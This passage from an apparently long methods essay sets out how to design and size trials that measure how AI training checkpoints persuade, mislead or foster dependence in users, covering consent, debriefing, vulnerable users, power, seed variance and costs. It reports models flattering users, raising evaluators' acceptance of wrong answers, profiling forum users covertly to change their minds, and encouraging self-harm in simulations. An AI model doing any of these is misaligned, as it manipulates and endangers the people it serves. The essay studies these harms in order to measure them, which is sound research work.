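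The generic comments earned a delta 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the fine-tuned model's 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by human users. The model trained to imitate comments that had changed people's minds was therefore less persuasive than the ordinary models, although the conditions also used different base systems. Like Hackenburg and colleagues' weak results from SFT on successful conversations, this is a hint that copying persuasive text is a poor way to learn persuasion.

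These percentages exclude posts that their writers later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. Writers could have deleted their posts after the comment appeared, so the deletions raise the same problem as dropout. If the deletions were spread evenly across the conditions, the true rate for personalised comments could be anywhere from 8% (if none of the missing posters would have awarded a delta) to 63% (if all of them would have).

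The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team planned to tell the forum after it ended. They had a fair scientific reason for working in the field, since paid participants know they are being watched and may respond differently from people who have come to argue about something they care about. But telling people afterwards gave them no chance to refuse before a model profiled them and tried to change their minds.

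A checkpoint study has much less to gain from secrecy. Participants must not know which checkpoint they are talking to, but researchers can tell them everything else, including that they are talking to an AI system, that it may be wrong or one-sided, and that the researchers are studying its effect on them. This warning may make people more guarded and so reduce every checkpoint's influence. The comparison stays fair because participants in all arms receive the warning, but the difference between checkpoints may be smaller than it would be among unsuspecting users.

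### Debriefing and vulnerable users

After the final rating, researchers should tell participants what the model was and which of its claims were false. They should send the same information to people who left early, who may also have read the false claims. If the study includes a follow-up a month later, debriefing people on the first day would remove some of the influence the researchers hope to measure, but waiting would leave people with false beliefs for a month. That delay is defensible if the false claim is about a tram's passenger numbers, but not if it is about a drug dose, so long follow-ups should stick to subjects on which a mistaken belief would do no harm.

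A trial that screens out the users most at risk could miss the effect entirely if the harm falls only on them, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Screening is also hard to do well. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) sorted users of companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, into groups with different habits. Problematic use was highest in two groups, which the paper labels lonely moderate users and fulfilled dependent users. A loneliness questionnaire might identify the first group but miss the second.

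A cautious study would test the checkpoints on simulated vulnerable users first, then on people who seem robust, and would admit people at higher risk only with close monitoring and a rule for stopping. If a checkpoint encourages self-harm in the simulations, learning more about its influence would not justify giving it to a vulnerable person.

### Conversations over several weeks

A single conversation can change someone's opinion about a tram, but it would take many to make them dependent on a chatbot or gradually less confident in their own judgement. Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbot use that last for weeks, though these don't compare training stages.

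In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people started a 21-day study, either using a companion chatbot or in a control group, and 155 finished. The reported percentages imply that about 12 of 90 people left the chatbot group and about 16 of 93 left the control group, so dropout was slightly higher in the control group. Nearly all of them left before the survey on day 14. Of those who finished, 86% also answered a survey four weeks later.

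That is good retention for three weeks, but the main analysis covered only the people who finished. The researchers had registered this choice in advance, which prevents anyone from switching to a more flattering analysis later. It doesn't make the remaining groups comparable, though, and worst-case bounds from these dropout rates would span about 30% of the scale. A checkpoint trial could reduce the problem by asking everyone to complete a week of short surveys before random assignment. Most people who were going to lose interest would then leave before they were assigned to an arm, so their leaving couldn't make the arms differ.

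Small losses also add up over repeated sessions. Losing 1% of the remaining participants after each of 20 sessions leaves 82% of the original group, and losing 2% leaves 67%.

The four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured outcomes closer to the ones a long checkpoint study would need. By the end, participants were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use. They were also less lonely but socialised less with other people. But every participant had a chatbot, and the paper acknowledges that holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising. Randomly assigning people to different checkpoints over the same weeks would keep these seasonal effects from biasing the comparison. The study would still need a group without a chatbot to show whether the better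 checkpoint was harmless or only less harmful than the other.

Researchers would have to keep each checkpoint frozen for the whole trial and give all of them the same way of remembering earlier sessions. They would also have to decide whether to limit how long people use them. If everyone gets a fixed ten minutes a day, the arms differ only in what happens during those minutes. A feedback-trained checkpoint that people can use freely might have more influence simply because they spend longer with it, and for dependence that extra time is probably much of the effect.

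## How many users, questions and training runs are needed

Even if two groups of people talk to the same checkpoint, their average ratings will change by slightly different amounts by chance. A study needs enough users to distinguish a real difference between checkpoints from this variation. It also needs multiple questions and training runs, because a million people discussing one tram line with one trained model would provide evidence about only that question and that training run.

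### Users in each arm

The calculation starts from σ, the residual standard deviation. It measures how widely users' final ratings spread around the values that a regression predicts from their first rating, their question and their arm. With n users in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of:

standard error = √(2σ²/n)

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the true difference is zero. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists, and Wharton's *Guidelines for Stat Power Sample Size* (2021) describes 80% as a frequent benchmark. To reach it, the true difference δ must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The first 1.96 reach the threshold, and another 0.84 ensure that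 only 20% of estimates fall short of it. Solving for n gives:

n per arm = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

The table uses an assumed σ of 18 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Three of its rows use differences that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

| True difference between arms (points) | Users per arm |
|---|---:|
| 5 | 200 |
| 3.5 (two releases of GPT-4o) | 420 |
| 2.3 (a reward model picking each reply) | 960 |
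| 2 | 1,270 |
| 1 | 5,090 |
| 0.3 (SFT on persuasive conversations) | 56,500 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of users it needs. The usual conventions accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, though a missed effect may be the worse error in a study of possible harm. Raising the power to 90%, which cuts the chance of a miss to 10%, takes about a third more users.

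The figure of 18 is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against published results. The first two studies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments against human persuaders included 1,108 conversations with random laypeople and 1,547 control conversations. The 95% interval for the laypeople's influence was 2.8 points wide, which implies a σ of about 18. Their comparison of coached debaters with a slowed-down AI implies about 21. Both estimates are approximate because many participants had several conversations, which the statistical model took into account. If σ is 21, every number in the table rises by 36%.

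Asking for a rating before the conversation is the cheapest way to lower σ. If users' final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and correlate with their first ratings at r, then:

residual standard deviation = 30 × √(1 − r²)

With r at 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 18 points. Without a first rating, it is 30, and researchers would need about 565 users per arm instead of 200 to detect a 5-point difference.

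Subtracting the first rating from the final one works almost as well in this case, giving a standard deviation of 19. But if r were only 0.4, subtraction would give 33, which is worse than ignoring the first rating, while the regression would give 27. Averaging the answers to several questions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with three, should raise r by making each rating less noisy.

### Right and wrong verdicts

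When each person gives a yes or no, the spread depends on the proportions themselves. For proportions p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

n per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Wen and colleagues found that the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with their general reward. About 65 independent judgements per arm would be enough to detect a rise of that size, but detecting a rise of 5 percentage points from the same starting rate would take about 1,570 per arm.

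These judgements must be independent, and 20 verdicts from one evaluator are not. A trusting evaluator accepts more wrong answers than a suspicious one, so each further verdict from the same person tells researchers less than a verdict from someone new. If each person gives m verdicts and any two of them correlate at ρ, researchers have to multiply the number of verdicts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

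If each person gives 20 verdicts and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 65 verdicts per arm then become about 190, from ten people, and the 1,570 become about 4,550, from 228 people. Asking each person for more verdicts soon stops helping, because one person's verdicts can't count as more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is ten in this example.

This calculation applies when each evaluator sees only one checkpoint. If each evaluator judges both, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, comparing each person with themselves removes differences in how trusting people generally are. People still differ in how they react to the change of checkpoint, but this is usually a smaller problem.

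Studies need the same care when users take part several times. The 16,088 conversations about politics in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with humans came from 4,055 people, who had about four each. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6, and those conversations would provide about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. Their regression allowed for differences between people and for the number of conversations each person had already had. A checkpoint study should also avoid giving one user several checkpoints, because the first may change how the person reacts to the second.

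### Rare vulnerability

If 2% of real users were as vulnerable as the minority in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and training raised the model's influence on them by 20 points without changing its influence on anyone else, average influence would rise by only 0.4 points. Detecting that rise would take about 31,800 users per arm, about 640 of them vulnerable. If researchers could identify vulnerable people in advance and recruit only them, 13 per arm would be enough.

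Researchers can reduce the number of users they need by recruiting people with a risk factor, such as heavy reliance on chatbots. Suppose a short questionnaire selects 5% of the population, and a fifth of those selected are vulnerable. The average influence in this group would be 4 points, and the study would need about 350 users per arm, a few more than the simple formula gives because a mixture of strong and absent reactions widens the spread. Finding these 700 people would mean screening 14,000, but a one-minute questionnaire costs much less than a conversation. The questionnaire would still miss half of the vulnerable users, and researchers would learn nothing about them from the study.

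Another option is an upper-tail test, which compares the share of users in each arm who move up by more than some large amount. This helps detect rare harm only if the affected users move much further than unaffected users do by chance. With σ at 18, many unaffected users end up 20 or 30 points above their predicted rating. Even at the best threshold, a tail test for the example above would need about 32,000 users per arm, no fewer than a test of the average.

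If the vulnerable 2% moved by 60 points, a comparison of averages would need at least 3,500 users per arm, whereas counting the users who ended up more than 50 points above their predicted rating would take about 760. The question would have to be one on which the vulnerable users start at 40 or below, since otherwise they could not move up by 60 points. Researchers must choose the threshold before they see the data, because among many possible thresholds one will probably show a difference by chance.

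### Whether the reward matters more for some claims

Some of the most useful predictions are about interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, one might predict that rewarding approval increases a model's influence more for false claims than for true ones. To test this, researchers have to estimate the reward's effect separately for each kind of claim and subtract one estimate from the other.

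In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why this takes so many people. Suppose N people are split evenly between two arms, and half of each arm discuss a true claim. The standard error of the reward's average effect is 2σ/√N. The interaction compares four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N. Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is therefore a quarter as large, and matching the original power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

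For instance, the reward might raise influence by 3 points for true claims and 5 for false ones, so the average effect is 4 and the interaction is 2. If σ is 18, detecting the average effect would take about 640 people in total, and detecting the interaction would take about 10,200.

The first step in Gelman's argument is arithmetic, provided the groups are equal in size and spread. The second is a judgement about how large interactions usually are, and it can easily be wrong in a particular case. If the two effects were 2 and 6 points, the interaction would be as large as the average effect, and detecting it would take four times as many people. If they were 0 and 8, it would take no more people than detecting the average effect. An interaction can even be easier to detect than the average effect. In the earlier invented comparison with a model rewarded for correctness, rewarding approval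 raised influence towards false claims by 6 points and lowered influence towards true ones by 5. About 340 people in total could detect that 11-point interaction, even though the average effect is only half a point.

Researchers need to write down the pattern they expect before choosing a sample size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a methods article from a psychology journal, distinguishes 12 types of interaction by their shape and the size of the separate effects.

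A study too small to detect an interaction reliably can also mislead when it finds one. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for an average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size, and that significant estimates of the interaction are more than three times its true size, on average. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes another common mistake, claiming an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. If the reward's effect is 5 points with p = 0.03 for false claims and 3 points with p = 0.20 for true ones, the study has not shown that the two effects differ.

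### Questions as a sample

Researchers who want to draw conclusions about opinions in general, and not only about the tram line, have to treat their questions as a sample from all the questions they might have asked. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about the words in language experiments, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended it in 2012 to the faces and scenarios that social psychologists show participants.

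Suppose the true difference between two checkpoints varies from question to question with a standard deviation of ω. If both arms use the same Q questions, the variance of the estimated difference increases by:

variance from questions = ω²/Q

The number of users doesn't appear in this term. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues. Part of that variation is due to chance, but the range suggests that ω is around 2 points. With one question, the standard error could never fall below 2 points. Ten questions would lower this limit to 0.6 and forty to 0.3. Using forty questions costs almost nothing extra, since each user can still discuss only one.

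Their main analysis adjusts for each issue's average but doesn't treat the ten issues as a random sample, so its margin of error strictly applies only to those ten. The 707 issues in their earlier experiments are a much firmer basis for claims about issues in general.

Factual questions also vary in difficulty. In Jones and colleagues' norming study, the share of people who answered correctly without advice ranged from 19% to 88% across 30 questions that were meant to be similarly hard. A misleading checkpoint can lower accuracy much further on a question that 88% of people get right than on one that 19% get right.

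### Training runs

The same argument applies to the trained models, and a study can't fix the problem as cheaply. Two runs with the same data and reward but different random seeds see the training examples in a different order and, in reinforcement learning, sample different answers. If influence varies between such runs with a standard deviation of τ, and each arm has K runs with n users each, then:

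variance of the difference = 2τ²/K + 2σ²/(Kn)

If τ is 1 point and each arm has one run, the first term is 2, so the standard error can't fall below √2, or about 1.4 points, however many users take part. The reward would have to add at least about 4 points for the study to have 80% power. With one run per arm, researchers also can't estimate τ, so they can't tell how much of their result is due to the seed.

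A company that wants to know whether one checkpoint is safe to release can ignore τ, because its customers will use only that checkpoint. But a claim about what rewarding approval does to models needs repeated training runs, which most comparisons of training stages lack. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, for example, can compare recipes but not repeated runs of one recipe.

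The next table shows the smallest true difference that a study could detect with 80% power when a fixed number of users is divided equally among the runs, with τ = 1 and σ = 18. The figures account for the added uncertainty of estimating the variation from only a few runs.

| Runs per arm | 1,000 users per arm | 4,000 users per arm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |
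| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |

Ten runs with 1,000 users detect a smaller effect than three runs with 4,000.

### How much repeated runs differ

Nobody seems to have measured τ for influence on users, but several papers report how much the behaviour of post-trained models depends on the seed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in varying proportions. They repeated each sequence of training stages with three seeds and measured how often the model sided with Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the stages.

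The variation between runs depended on the training method. In two of the three models, runs that ended with reinforcement learning straight after SFT had a standard deviation of 0.064, compared with 0.012 and 0.023 for DPO after SFT. In the third model, the two methods varied about equally. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is less repeatable because the model trains on answers it samples itself. A study that uses reinforcement learning may therefore need more runs than one that uses DPO.

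Other kinds of behaviour also vary between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data five times each, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%, though some of that gap came from randomness in the answers rather than in the training. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents ran the training, most standard deviations in ability test scores across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9.

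The variation between runs can be larger than the effects researchers are looking for. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, when fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters, differences between seeds exceeded the effect of every change of data or recipe it tested. All three runs always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but their share of replies without a proper answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Because variation can differ this much between measures, τ for influence needs its own estimate.

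The variation in influence between training runs, τ, may be fairly small. If the model from one run flattered users in 6 percentage points more of its conversations than the model from another, and flattery added 5 points of influence in each of those conversations, its average influence would be only 0.3 points higher. Differences in how much information the models give could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more influence, so if runs differed by two claims per conversation, τ would be around 0.6.

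A small pilot won't settle the question, because an estimate of τ from three runs has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times it, even before allowing for noise from users.

### Pairing runs and resampling them

Researchers can remove some of the variation by pairing runs. They repeat SFT with several seeds, then train one copy of each SFT checkpoint on approval and another on the control reward. Any quirk of an SFT run affects both copies, so it cancels when researchers subtract one copy's result from the other's. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does something similar with five seeds, comparing each DPO model with the SFT model from the same seed. The gains varied between seeds by much less than the average gain.

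Starting every run from one SFT checkpoint takes less compute, but the result is then established only for that checkpoint. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% for three runs of its final training stage from a shared starting point, and warns that these figures don't cover variation in the full training process.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) provide a method for handling runs and questions together. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an older and much smaller language model from Google, with different seeds. The copies' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 on a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to.

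The multi-bootstrap draws 25 runs at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and resamples the test items in the same way. It recalculates the difference between two training methods on this sample, then repeats the whole process a thousand times. The p-value is the share of samples in which the supposedly better method does worse.

They used it to compare two ways of reducing the bias, one of which seemed better by 0.064. Resampling only the runs gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the test items gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the apparently strong result could easily have been due to chance. When they paired each copy of BERT with a version of itself given extra training, they found a clear reduction in bias of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

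A checkpoint study would resample runs, questions and the users within each run. This doesn't work well with very few runs, since three runs allow only ten distinct samples of runs. It is then safer to average the users' results within each run and compare the averages with a t-test, which gives wider confidence intervals when there are few runs.

### A costed example

Suppose researchers want to detect a 3-point effect of rewarding users' approval, compared with a random reward. They assume that σ is 18, τ is 1 and ω is 2, and they use 40 questions.

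The cost estimate starts from the rate of about £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants. At that rate, a 25-minute session costs £5, and the estimate adds £2 for fees and running the model. A reinforcement learning run uses eight rented GPUs for three days at £2 an hour each, or about £1,150. The £2 allowance and the computing costs are guesses, and a larger model would cost far more to train.

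The most economical number of users per run is:

users per run = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a run / cost of a user) = 18 × √(1,150/7) ≈ 230

This formula leaves out the penalty for having few runs, so the researchers choose somewhat more runs with fewer users, with eight runs per arm and 150 users per run. The runs then contribute 0.25 to the variance of the difference, the users 0.54 and the questions 0.10. The standard error is 0.94, so the study can detect a difference of about 2.8 points.

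They also train a positive control on measured attitude change, and include smaller groups for the SFT checkpoint and the neutral conversation.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations for training the reward models | 6,000 | £42,000 |
| Reinforcement learning runs (eight in each of three arms) | 24 | £27,600 |
| Users who talk to the trained checkpoints | 3,600 | £25,200 |
| Users who talk to the SFT checkpoint or have the neutral conversation | 800 | £5,600 |
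| Total | | £100,400 |

This leaves out salaries and the few extra participants needed to replace those who drop out. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies comparing AI with human persuaders, between 3.5% and 5% of participants never gave a final rating.

Collecting the feedback is the largest cost, and six thousand conversations may still be too few. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on about nine times as many, and using it to select replies added only 2.3 points. The positive control would need a larger effect than that to be detected reliably, so it makes sense to pilot it before paying for the rest of the study.

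If every run in the approval arm uses the same reward model, they will all share its faults, and averaging over eight runs won't remove them. The researchers could instead train a separate reward model for each run on a different random selection of the ratings, which would add little to the cost.

Detecting an effect of 1 point with 100 questions would take about 50 runs and 14,500 users per arm. The two main arms alone would cost over £300,000, not including the cost of collecting feedback.

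### Reporting that nothing changed

If the difference between the arms isn't significant, researchers can't conclude that the reward had no effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one. They can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, they can call the arms equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and each has a 5% error rate.

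When the true difference is zero, the number of users needed for 80% power is:

n per arm = 17.1 × σ²/margin²

With σ at 18 and no variation between runs or questions, this gives about 1,390 users per arm for a margin of 2 points and 5,550 for a margin of 1 point. Ruling out an effect therefore takes slightly more users than detecting one of the same size.

The £100,000 study would have 80% power to show equivalence within about 3 points. If it found a difference of 0.5 points, the 90% interval would run from −1.2 to 2.2, which would show that the arms were equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. With a 2-point margin, the researchers would have to report that the study showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

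The margin should depend on what would matter to users, not on the study's budget. If the positive control worked, one option is to set the margin at a fraction of its effect, such as a quarter of the effect of rewarding attitude change.

Two checkpoints can also be equivalent on average even if a few people are seriously harmed. The 0.4-point average in the vulnerability example would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Researchers who report equivalence should give a separate interval for users at higher risk, even if it is too wide to rule anything out.
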